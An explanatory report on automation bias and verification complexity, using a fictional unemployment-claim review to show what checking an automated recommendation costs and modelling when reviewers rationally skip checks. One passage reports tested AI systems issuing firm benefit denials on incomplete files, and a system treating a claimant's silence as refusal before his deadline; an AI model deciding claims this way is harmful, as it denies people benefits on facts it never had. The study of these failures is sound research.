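# Verification complexity: what it costs to check an automated recommendation, and why reviewers accept instead

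## Automation bias and the idea of verification complexity

Verification complexity is the amount of work it takes to check whether an automated recommendation is correct. It depends on how many steps the check involves and how hard each step is. The idea is part of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It matters wherever software proposes decisions and a person approves them, as now happens at benefits offices, hospitals, health insurers, immigration authorities and companies whose AI agents write code.

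In an invented but ordinary case, a caseworker in a benefits office sees on her screen a claimant's name, an overpayment of $1,240 and the system's proposal to recover the money. Accepting takes one click. To check the sum, she has to open four months of payslips, convert fortnightly wages into calendar months, look up the earnings limit for each month and compare the result with what the office paid. That takes her twenty minutes, and if the system was right, the file looks the same as if she had accepted without checking.

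### The basic terms

The proposal on the screen is a recommendation, a decision that an automated system puts forward. The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who must accept, change or reject it. If she departs from the recommendation, for example by cutting the debt to $300, that is an override.

Checking, or verification, means comparing a recommendation with evidence and rules to find out whether it is correct, as she does when she compares the payslips with the earnings limits. A full check rebuilds the case from its sources, while a skim covers only what the system displays. The checking cost is the twenty minutes and the concentration she needs for the check. Even a full check can miss an error. If she would notice a wrong sum in eight cases out of ten, her detection probability is 80 per cent.

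The usual definition of automation bias comes from a 1998 study of airline cockpits by Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts from this definition. The caseworker shows automation bias when she clicks to accept because the system's sums usually look fine. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a recommendation or alert that is wrong, such as recovering $1,240 from someone who owes nothing. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The 2026 paper gives the example of a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan.

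Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. If 20 of 100 proposed debts are wrong and the caseworker approves 15 of those 20, her overreliance is 75 per cent. Her overall acceptance rate would not measure overreliance, since a reviewer who approves 95 debts out of 100 may be careless or may have an accurate system.

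A count of accepted errors also doesn't show how each one came about. Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. In an intermediate case, people look up everything they need and still act on the wrong advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point to experiments in which some people did this, an effect known as looking but not seeing. An easier check can help the caseworker who never opened the payslips, but it does much less for one who read them and trusted the system instead.

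Jovchevski and colleagues also hold that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the person, and they are inclined to exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. This distinction is sensible for assigning blame, but it doesn't help a claimant who receives a false debt notice, because a reviewer who has no time to check approves the same wrong recommendations as one who doesn't want to.

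### From cockpits and control rooms to the single task

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying worry before the term existed, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over from human operators. She observed that engineers install such a controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer takes more dimensions into account than a person can, and applies more exact criteria at greater speed, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable.

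Bainbridge concluded that where people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if other methods would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace the computer's steps back to the point of disagreement. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

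In an experiment that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, even though other indicators nearby in the cockpit contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, mostly thought operators did not use it because they had too many things to do at once. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that operators become complacent, or less watchful over an automated system, when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. The prevailing view was that automation bias, too, arises only when people do several tasks at once. The 2024 experiment *How do humans learn about the reliability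 of automation?* gave its participants nothing to do but classify vessels, yet its discussion still treats multitasking as an underlying cause of errors with automation in many workplaces.

Earlier research had hinted that the difficulty of getting the evidence also mattered. Skitka and colleagues, in work from around 2000 that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found that when all the relevant data were easy to get, believing that computers have superior judgment strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice. They argued that when information was harder to get, vigilance and effort mattered far more than this belief.

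Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested the multitasking view by reviewing the literature. They searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015 and screened 890 papers. They kept those in which people using an automated aid made errors but could have done the task by hand and verified whether the automation was correct. Forty papers qualified, only six of them in health care. For each task, Lyell and Coiera recorded its type, the type of automation and whether participants had other tasks, and they rated its verification complexity.

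*Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) restates the definition of verification complexity as the number of steps needed to check a system's output, where each step acquires, transforms, interprets or uses information. The paper calls for the law to make verifiability a minimum condition of human involvement. In the caseworker's check, she acquires the payslips, transforms fortnights into months, interprets the earnings limits and uses the result by comparing it with the payments. Interpreting an ambiguous exemption is clearly harder than fetching a payslip, so the measure has to include the difficulty of each step as well as the number of steps.

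Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high verification complexity, such as looking for cancer in radiological images or reading a heart trace that a computer has already interpreted. They proposed that the common factor is cognitive load, the demand a task places on attention and working memory. On this account, multitasking is only one way to overload a person. Lyell and colleagues add that verification complexity seems to accumulate across simultaneous tasks, so a pilot with many short checks may face a similar cognitive load to a radiologist with one long check.

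The review provides sound single-task cases of automation bias, which are enough to refute the claim that the bias occurs only in multitasking. The positive claim, that harder checks produce more bias, needs much more evidence. Lyell and Coiera themselves describe the literature as fragmented, with large discrepancies in how studies report the bias, and note that few papers gave the statistical significance of the effect against a control condition. Without a control group, it is hard to tell an error that the aid induced from one the person would have made alone. The review also compares different studies, whose tasks differ in many ways besides the work of checking. When Lyell and colleagues directly varied the amount of information in prescribing cases, the bias did not change. Because every participant in the 40 papers could verify the automation, the review does not apply to reviewers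 who cannot check at all, which was the situation that concerned Bainbridge.

### Hard problems and hard checks

Verification complexity is different from the difficulty of the task, because a hard task can have an answer that is easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take a computer years, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. The same can be true of office work. If a system searches 600 pages of medical records and points to the entry that establishes the date of a diagnosis, the reviewer can confirm the entry by opening one page.

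She has confirmed only that the entry exists. To find out whether another page contradicts it, she would have to check all 600 pages. Recommendations that rest on an absence generally require this kind of search. To verify even a short one, such as "No exemption applies," a reviewer has to compare every exemption with the file.

A single number can hide just as much. Hondrich and Ruschemeier mention COMPAS, a system that gives American judges a risk score for defendants. It used more than 130 input variables, but not the severity of the crime. Judges did not know this, so they probably left severity out of their assessment of risk. The score took no effort to read, but to use it properly, a judge would have had to know which factors it included and left out.

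A reviewer's sense of ease is a poor guide to whether they have reached the right answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) discusses a study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through challenging eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. The clinicians felt more confident and reported less mental effort with the system, even in cases where they started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

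For some tasks, checking a recommendation means doing the task itself. A radiologist who receives only a suggested category for a mammogram has to read the mammogram to check it. The suggestion therefore saves work only to the extent that the radiologist does not check it.

### Verification demands in recent work with AI

Most studies in the 2017 review concerned older kinds of automation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven were in health care, and the rest were in fields including defence, finance, public administration and personnel selection. Researchers most often measured automation bias as agreement with incorrect AI recommendations, though some counted how often people switched their answer to match the system's.

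The mammogram case is among the 35. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent, and that of highly experienced readers from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. Experience partly protected readers in this task, where checking a suggestion meant doing the whole reading again.

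Romeo and Conti suggest that people may overrely on a system to save mental effort, and not only because they trust it too much. They take this, along with experiments in which cognitive load and task complexity made people more susceptible to automation bias, as support for the importance of verification complexity. The support is indirect, because their catalogue of the 35 studies lists the field, participants, task and type of assistance but doesn't rate how hard each recommendation was to check. A complex task can be simple to check, as the factoring example shows.

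An experiment by Cao and colleagues may illustrate the difference. They gave 40 people two tasks under time pressure, spatial reasoning and estimating a count. Participants resisted the AI's suggestions more on spatial reasoning, which required more logical work. This may be because people can check a proposed spatial answer against the figure but can check a proposed count only by counting, though the experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

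More direct evidence comes from *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023), in which 93 participants chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. The researchers recorded the time participants spent at each level of the dashboard, their clicks and the pages they visited. Romeo and Conti report that participants who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, although people who check more may also be better at choosing candidates. Telling participants that the system could make errors increased checking, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Participants checked less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single matching score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions did not get measurably worse, so less checking does not always mean more errors.

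Three studies in the review did not find automation bias. In decisions about teachers' contracts, police incidents and mental health diagnoses, people tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought and to doubt advice that did not. Romeo and Conti object that this pattern cannot explain why radiologists in another study relied on AI advice even though they rated it as lower in quality. The three studies still fit the idea of verification complexity better than a general deference to machines. Comparing a recommendation with one's own first impression is the easiest check, but it misses any mistake that the reviewer and the system share.

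## What a reviewer must rebuild to check one case

In the United States, unemployment insurance temporarily pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. State agencies decide the claims and can refuse a worker who quit without good cause. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a claim usually proceeds. The worker explains why the job ended, and the employer gives its own account. If the accounts differ, an official has to gather more facts from the worker, the employer or both, which can take weeks.

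The following case is fictional. It builds on an example in *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) of a pay cut under Colorado's rules, and adds rules from Massachusetts and federal guidance, so it does not match the law of any one state.

A maintenance technician earned $35 an hour. On 4 May his employer announced a cut to $25, which took effect on Monday 11 May, and he quit on Friday 15 May. On 4 June a reviewer at the agency opens his unemployment claim. The system recommends refusing it on the grounds that he left without good cause and did not object to the new rate. Below the recommendation are a summary of the file and a reference to question 7 of the employer's questionnaire. Under the Colorado rule, he had good cause if the cut was unreasonable, he objected to it, and he did not accept the new terms.

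To find out whether a recommendation is right, a reviewer has to gather the evidence, find the policy that applies, put the events in order and rule out exceptions.

### Evidence

The reviewer can do the first three steps using only what is on her screen. She reads the technician's statement, reads the employer's answers and compares them. Both give the same dates and rates of pay. The technician writes that he left because of the pay cut, and the employer writes that the budget made the cut necessary.

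She needs other systems for two more steps. The payslips will show whether the $35 was all basic pay, which matters because, under the Colorado guidance, losing overtime or a shift premium does not make a cut unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed that pay. A labour-market database will give the local rate for the job, here $32 to $38.

The last two steps take a phone call or a letter. She has to ask the employer whether the cut applied only to the technician or to everyone in the same job, what state its finances were in and whether his colleagues accepted the cut, because whether it was unreasonable depends partly on those facts. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005) requires an agency to contact the employer whenever someone quits over working conditions. Under the department's 2012 revision, a reply such as "No protest" does not end that duty, because the employer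 may still have information the agency needs. She also has to ask the technician whether he objected and whether he tried anything else before leaving, such as requesting a transfer.

Neither written account mentions an objection. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer will notice the gap only if she compares the file with the facts the rule requires.

Afane and colleagues tested AI systems on this kind of gap. They wrote 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law and left facts needed for a decision out of 56 per cent of them. They gave four systems, all since superseded, the law and the agency's guidance. The systems were right on 84 to 90 per cent of complete cases, but withheld a decision on only 15 per cent of incomplete ones on average. Two of them withheld a decision on just 7 per cent of cases missing a single fact, which look most like complete cases. One system, Claude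 Sonnet 4.5, denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

Part of the failure came from the instructions, which asked for a clear determination. When the researchers told another system, GPT 5.2, to hold back if facts were missing, its score rose from 30 to 90 per cent on incomplete cases but fell from 85 to 68 per cent on complete ones. They also made the gaps by deleting facts, whereas real files contain vague and conflicting statements. The experiment still gives reviewers good reason not to treat a firm recommendation as a sign that the file was complete.

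### Policy

Finding the rule takes four steps, two of them away from the screen. She first confirms from the file that the technician quit, since different rules apply to dismissals. Then she looks up the provision on pay cuts. This can take a lot of reading. The Massachusetts Department of Unemployment Assistance's *Adjudication Handbook* (2020) has a 37-page chapter on voluntary leaving, and the test for telling a quit from a dismissal is in another chapter.

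She also needs the version of the rule in force on the relevant date. In July 2005 the U.S. Department of Labor changed the minimum time agencies must give people to answer a request from 48 hours to the close of the next business day. Its 2012 revision requires two business days. If an agency leaves a phone message at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday, the 2005 wording permits a deadline on Wednesday evening, but the 2012 wording permits none before 4 p.m. on Thursday. A reviewer with the older text would approve a deadline that was too early.

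Finally, she applies the rule to the facts. The new rate is 29 per cent below the old one and $7 below the bottom of the local range, but the rule sets no figure at which a cut becomes unreasonable. She has to weigh these numbers against what the employer tells her about its finances and the other technicians.

Federal quality reviews give this judgment as much weight as all the fact-finding. The U.S. Department of Labor awards 45 points out of 100 for applying law and policy correctly, 15 each for facts from the claimant, the employer and others, and 10 for the written decision. The pass mark is 95, so a decision that earns nothing on any one element fails. States are supposed to have 75 per cent of their sampled decisions pass, but Ho and colleagues calculate that they met this target only 52 per cent of the time from 2010 to 2019. A decision with the right outcome can fail because it is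 poorly explained, but the figures suggest that officials often struggle with these tasks even without an automated recommendation to check.

A system can also leave all of this work to the reviewer. Ho and colleagues describe a model that Wisconsin's agency developed with Google, using past decisions, to clear a backlog of claims during the pandemic. It gave each application a confidence score, then either lifted the hold on payment or left the claim to staff. Its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 per cent. A confidence score doesn't show which provision decides a case, so anyone checking a case would have to find that provision unaided.

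### Chronology

The technician's case has one timeline at work and another at the agency. The reviewer can use the screen to put the announcement, the pay cut and the resignation in order. An objection helps the technician only if he made it before he left. The reviewer also has to decide whether he accepted the new terms by working for a week at $25.

For the agency's timeline, she opens the log of requests and replies. It shows that a colleague left the technician a voicemail at 4 p.m. on Tuesday 2 June, asking whether he had objected to the cut. Under the 2012 guidance, he has until at least 4 p.m. on Thursday to answer. She then checks the recommendation and finds that the system produced it at 9 a.m. that Thursday and counted his silence as a "no". If she signs before 4 p.m., the agency will have decided the case before his time to answer has ended.

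The fourth step is to look for replies that nobody has added to the file yet. On 6 May the technician emailed his supervisor to object to the cut, and a copy may be among the day's uploads.

The agency must be able to document all of this. For a voicemail, the file has to show when the caller left it, what deadline it gave and whether anyone replied. Written requests also have deadlines. The Massachusetts Department of Unemployment Assistance gives the claimant and the employer ten days each to answer its first questionnaire, so even a simple chronology can cover several weeks.

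### Exceptions

Many states have special provisions that always allow or always refuse payment when someone quits for a particular reason. The federal handbook lists seven examples, and says the list is far from complete: leaving for domestic or marital reasons, to join a spouse or companion, to take another job, to study, to become self-employed or to retire, and losing a job over union dues or membership. The Massachusetts Department of Unemployment Assistance also has rules on domestic violence and leaves of absence, which are in a different chapter from voluntary leaving. Another exception removes the duty to try reasonable alternatives before quitting if trying would have been futile.

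The reviewer can stop as soon as she finds an exception that settles the case. If exactly one of the ten applies and she tests them in random order, she will find it after 5.5 tests on average. To confirm that none applies, she has to test all ten. She also has to know that there are ten, which means searching the law for provisions that the recommendation does not mention.

The reviewer can quickly compare each exception with the file, but this settles only the exceptions that the file contradicts. The technician said he left over pay, so retirement is unlikely, but he may also have left because of domestic violence and not wanted to mention it on a form. The Massachusetts rules on domestic violence include a section headed "Documentation not required", so she can't rule it out just because there is no document, and she has to ask him.

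A summary makes such gaps harder to see. If a file should contain eleven documents and one never arrived, an accurate summary of the other ten reads as smoothly as a summary of a complete file. Afane and colleagues therefore made it a principle of their method that the system must treat an unstated fact as unknown and not infer from silence that it doesn't exist.

| Job | On the screen | In another system | By phone or letter |
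|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (7 steps) | Read the claimant's statement; read the employer's answers; compare them | Open the payslips; look up the local rate of pay | Ask the employer about the cut; ask the claimant about his objection |
| Policy (4 steps) | Confirm that he quit; apply the rule to the facts | Find the rule; find the version in force | None |
| Chronology (4 steps) | Order the events at work; compare the deadline with the recommendation's date | Open the log of requests; look for unfiled replies | None |
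| Exceptions (12 steps) | Compare ten exceptions with the file | Compile the list of exceptions | Ask the claimant about those that the file leaves open |
| All jobs (27 steps) | 17 steps | 7 steps | 3 steps |

The total of 27 steps means little by itself because it depends on how finely the work is divided, but the distribution of the steps is more informative. A reviewer who never leaves the screen can complete 17 of them and still not learn that the technician objected. The three steps that involve other people take most of the elapsed time because each must allow at least two business days for an answer.

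Some cases need less work. If a claimant quit only because the job was boring, the federal handbook lets the official skip the questions about working conditions and alternatives, since the answers could not change the result.

### Kinds of check and the errors they find

A plausibility check tests whether the recommendation makes sense on its face. It would catch a refusal for misconduct in a case where the worker quit, or a resignation dated before the pay cut that supposedly caused it. It misses any error that fits the surrounding facts. Kawada and Kellis (2026) give an arithmetical example in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a study of how AI models use outside information. The correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If a calculator shows 138, a reviewer can see from the last digit that it is wrong. If it shows 137, the last digit is right, and the reviewer has to redo the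 calculation to find the mistake. The technician's refusal is the second kind of error, because it fits the dates, the rates of pay and the rule.

The reviewer could instead check one decisive fact, whether the technician objected. If he sends her his email of 6 May, it shows that the stated ground for refusal is wrong, although the refusal could still be right if the cut was reasonable. If he admits that he never objected, the stated ground is correct, but an exception might still apply. A phone call can therefore expose one error, but the reviewer will probably choose a fact that the recommendation mentions and overlook one that it leaves out.

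The reference to question 7 is even quicker to check, but the check is misleading. She opens the questionnaire and finds the question with the employer's answer beside it, so the reference is genuine. However, the question is about formal grievances, and the employer has ticked "no". That doesn't support the statement that the technician did not object, since he could have objected by email or in conversation. She can confirm with a click that the source exists, but to find out whether it supports the claim, she has to read it, recall exactly what the rule requires and compare the two.

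Each year, American states carry out a full check, or full recomputation, on random samples of unemployment insurance (UI) claims by "reconstructing the UI claims process" (U.S. Department of Labor, *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*). Investigators use the existing file but also interview people again and collect new evidence. Re-examining one refusal based on how a job ended takes 6.85 staff hours, including the time to record and send the results, according to the Department's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024). The claimant and the employer each spend about another hour. At the Department's rate of $58.13 an hour, the staff time alone costs about $400.

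These investigations give some idea of what ordinary checking misses. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that 11 per cent of such refusals in 2023 were improper. In about a fifth of the improper refusals, the agency had followed its procedure, which could not have detected the error. In half of them, the agency had identified the issue and then taken the wrong action. More searching might have helped with the undetected errors, but it would have done little where officials had already found the problem. The figures cover refusals in general, so they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in automated recommendations.

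Even careful reviewers can disagree about the same file. Before a decision can fail a federal quality review, the U.S. Department of Labor requires two people to assess it independently, and a third if they disagree. The Department does not expect a full recomputation of every claim. In its standard for investigations, it warns against work so exhaustive that it unduly delays payment or costs too much.

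### Why the cost depends on who checks

The step-based definition of verification complexity describes the work in a case, but not how much of it a particular reviewer has already done. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, analyses the work of checking a scientific paper. Reviewers have to identify the main claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author left unstated, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions.

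Most of this applies to the technician's case. The main claim is that he quit without good cause, and the unstated assumption is that silence means he did not object. Ma argues that an author works out the structure of an argument once, while everyone who checks it has to reconstruct that structure. Ma is discussing research papers and gives no measured times, but the argument explains why a second reviewer may need almost as long as the first if the first kept no record of how she reached her view.

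Someone who did the original work can skip most of the reconstruction. Trattner (2026) argues this in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, using Norwegian newspapers as the example. At VG, the largest, an AI model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model screens the suggestions before journalists check them, and in some newsrooms an editor also checks them. The 200 checks are therefore split among many people, each of whom knows the story they are checking.

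At another newspaper, Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of finished articles. Its development editor estimates that a reporter needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version of their own article, compared with three to five minutes to write one. An editor's check adds a minute or two, so the two checks together could take about four minutes, as long as writing the text by hand.

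These are one editor's guesses, and the newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre. Trattner also acknowledges that the checks may be quick because summarising a finished article produces few errors, or because a reporter who knows the material spots them faster. In a survey that Trattner cites, office workers estimated that each piece of poor AI-generated work took them nearly two hours to deal with, but this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the documents were longer as well as unfamiliar.

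In the technician's case, the colleague who left the voicemail is in a similar position to the reporter. She knows the agency is still waiting for an answer, so she would see within seconds that "did not object" is premature, while the reviewer has to open the log to find out. But if she never thought to ask whether the other technicians took a pay cut, she is unlikely to notice that the recommendation ignores the question. A newcomer has to do more work but may notice what someone familiar with the case overlooked.

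Knowing the rules also makes checking easier, but learning them takes a long time. Ho and colleagues report that official training for unemployment claims staff takes six to eight weeks, but mention a California employee who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. When the state's agency hired extra staff early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times longer because experienced workers had to train them.

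Automation can add work when reviewers do not trust what the system has already done. In Connecticut, a software robot prepared food assistance renewals and marked some as needing no further check. The average time to a decision rose, and officials thought poorly trained workers had distrusted the robot and repeated its work. That average also depends on how long clients take to reply, so it is only a rough measure of the extra effort.

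If software gathers the evidence as well as recommending a decision, the reviewer may save a lot of searching, but she starts without the knowledge that made the reporter's check so quick. Ho and colleagues describe a tool for unemployment appeals in Nevada that analyses hearing transcripts and documents and recommends a decision. It reportedly cuts the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes, and officials stress that a person reviews every decision. A referee who conducted the hearing might manage a useful check in five minutes, because she has already heard both sides. Someone new to the case would have to read the transcript first, and in five minutes could probably do little more than check that the recommendation is plausible.

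## When accepting without checking is the cheaper choice

A twenty-minute check of the proposed $1,240 debt benefits the caseworker only if the recommendation is wrong and she notices the error, because she then avoids whatever a wrong acceptance would have cost her. Checking therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the detection probability, L is the reviewer's own loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and c is the checking cost.

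Suppose the system is wrong in 4 per cent of cases and the caseworker would notice 80 per cent of its errors. In a hundred checks she spends 2,000 minutes and catches 3.2 errors, or one for every 625 minutes of work. Checking is worth her time only if a wrong acceptance would lose her more than 625 minutes, which is over ten hours. If the system is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the loss has to exceed 2,500 minutes, more than a full working week.

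Most wrong approvals cause a reviewer a smaller loss than that. If one in fifty comes back to her, and each of those takes two eight-hour days to sort out, she loses an average of about 19 minutes per wrong approval. At an error rate of 4 per cent, a check would then benefit her only if it took less than 37 seconds. A caseworker who cares about claimants has a larger L, because harming someone is also a loss to her, so the rule also covers reviewers who are not selfish.

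The agency could count the claimant's loss instead. At the U.S. Department of Labor's rate of $58.13 an hour, a twenty-minute check costs $19.38. With an error rate of 4 per cent, the check prevents an average loss of $39.68 to the claimant, so it is worth making. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it prevents only $9.92, so it is not worth making. Accepting some recommendations unchecked would make sense even if the reviewer bore the claimant's whole $1,240 debt, although that figure leaves out the harm a false demand can do to someone who cannot pay. The conflict arises when a check is worth its cost to the claimant but not to the reviewer who has to make it.

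Suppose the caseworker can also do a one-minute skim, which catches 10 per cent of errors. At an error rate of 4 per cent, going on to a full check takes 19 more minutes per case and catches another 2.8 errors per hundred cases, so it is worthwhile only if her loss from a missed error exceeds about 679 minutes. If that loss is 650 minutes, a full check is better for her than no check, but a skim is better still.

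The rule leaves out false alarms, where the reviewer checks a correct recommendation and rejects it. If the system errs in 1 per cent of cases, and she catches 80 per cent of those errors but wrongly objects to 2 per cent of correct recommendations, a hundred checks produce about two false alarms and 0.8 real catches. As systems improve, a larger share of her objections will be mistaken, which further reduces the value of checking.

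A more accurate system can result in more uncaught errors if reviewers stop checking its recommendations. Suppose a caseworker loses 900 minutes whenever she accepts a wrong recommendation. When the system errs in 4 per cent of cases, she checks each recommendation fully and misses 0.8 errors per hundred. After an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, neither a full check nor a skim is worth her time, so she accepts every recommendation and one error per hundred reaches claimants.

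### How checking uses up the time saved

Suppose deciding a case by hand takes 25 minutes. Automation saves 5 minutes per case if the reviewer does a full 20-minute check, and 24 minutes if the reviewer skims the recommendation for one minute. An agency that bases its staffing on the 24-minute saving gives reviewers only enough time to skim, even if its written procedure requires a full review.

A full check saves slightly less than 5 minutes, because the reviewer may have to decide the case again when she finds an error. If that takes another 25 minutes, it adds 0.8 minutes to the average case at an error rate of 4 per cent. At an error rate of 25 per cent, it adds 5 minutes and the saving disappears. A skim saves more time than a full check at any error rate, so the least careful office can look the most productive when offices are compared by time saved.

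In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), a cognitive engineer calls the work of checking AI output the "verification burden". One executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI told the engineer that she now sets aside time to check them thoroughly. The article traces the problem to what David Woods in 1985 called the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the automation in practice makes the decision but a person remains responsible for it. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026), in the trade publication Accounting Today, reports the same loss of time. These accounts support the direction of the effect but don't show its size.

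### A model of delegation and verification

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system and check the result. She chooses the probability x of delegating (they write it as d, which already stands for detection probability above) and a checking effort s between 0 and 1. The detection function φ(s) is the chance that this effort reveals an error. It is zero when she makes no effort, and each equal increase in effort adds less than the one before. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand.

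Let h be the chance that she succeeds by hand and m the chance that the AI system succeeds. Then

chance of success = (1 − x)h + xm + x(1 − m)φ(s)h

The three terms cover tasks the reviewer does correctly by hand, tasks the system gets right, and tasks the system gets wrong but she corrects. Her effort goes into doing tasks by hand, checking the system's work, and redoing tasks in which she finds an error.

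The worker's utility, a score for how good the outcome is for her, is her benefit from success minus both her loss from failure and her costs. The institution has its own benefit and loss, usually larger than hers, and bears only part of the cost of her effort. She chooses x and s to maximise her own utility, and the institution has to accept the result.

In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds in 75 per cent of tasks by hand and the AI system in 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to her and failure costs her 6, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 0.3 of her effort cost. Using the AI system costs nothing. Manual work costs her 5(1 − β), where β is her efficiency, so at β = 0.5 it costs 2.5. The utilities are then:

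- Worker, by hand: 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0
- Worker, unchecked delegation: 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1
- Institution, by hand: 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75
- Institution, unchecked delegation: 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9

The worker gains 1.1 by delegating without checking, and the institution loses 1.85. She knows exactly how often the system fails and reasons correctly.

Whether she also checks depends on her verification ability, α. The detection function in the example is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), and each unit of checking effort lowers her payoff by 1. The first small amount of effort raises her detection probability at a rate of 2α per unit. Catching an error turns certain failure into a 75 per cent chance of success, which is worth 10.5 to her. Redoing the task uses up 2.5 of that, leaving a gain of 8. The system errs in 35 per cent of tasks, so some checking is worthwhile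 when 0.35 × 2α × 8 > 1, that is, when α exceeds about 0.18. This is the same checking rule, but L now allows for the work of correcting an error and the chance that the correction fails.

The same calculation for the institution gives a threshold of only about 0.02, because the institution gains 18.75 from a caught error and bears less than a third of the effort. So once a worker has delegated a task, the institution wants her to check the result even if she is very poor at checking. The table shows the worker's best choice at four levels of ability, using the default values with β = 0.5.

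| Verification ability (α) | Checking effort she chooses | Errors detected | Tasks completed correctly | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | None | None | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.03 | 8.48 |

The institution does as well as it did without the AI system only when α reaches about 0.37. Workers with α between 0.18 and 0.37 do check, but not enough to make up for the errors they let through. A manager who saw them checking could easily conclude that the arrangement was working.

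Workers would need little compensation to put in more effort. If the worker with α = 0.3 raised her effort from 0.49 to the maximum of 1, her utility would fall by only 0.10, while the institution's would rise by 0.81, to 7.06. An institution that could observe her effort could compensate her for that loss and still gain, but one that sees only whether the task succeeded cannot easily tell her extra effort from luck.

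### Why behaviour can change abruptly

For any fixed checking effort, the worker's utility is linear in x, so her best choice is to delegate every task or none, and a small change in her circumstances can move her from one to the other. Suppose her verification ability is low, at 0.1. At an efficiency of 0.73, manual work gives her 3.15 and unchecked delegation 3.10, so she works by hand. At 0.71, manual work gives her only 3.05, so she delegates everything without checking. This 0.02 difference in efficiency, which the institution would hardly notice, lowers the institution's utility from about 7.1 to 4.9.

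If a worker already delegates, her checking can begin gradually, with almost no effort when her verification ability is just above the threshold and more as it rises. But a worker who moves from manual work to checked delegation switches abruptly. At an efficiency of 0.8, the switch happens between verification abilities of 0.35 and 0.36, and the institution's utility falls from 7.20 to 7.05 even though the worker has become better at checking.

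A better AI system can have the same effect. Suppose its success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a verification ability of 0.1 used to get 3.5 from manual work and 3.1 from unchecked delegation. Unchecked delegation now gives her 3.8, so she switches to it. Her success rate falls from 75 to 70 per cent, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

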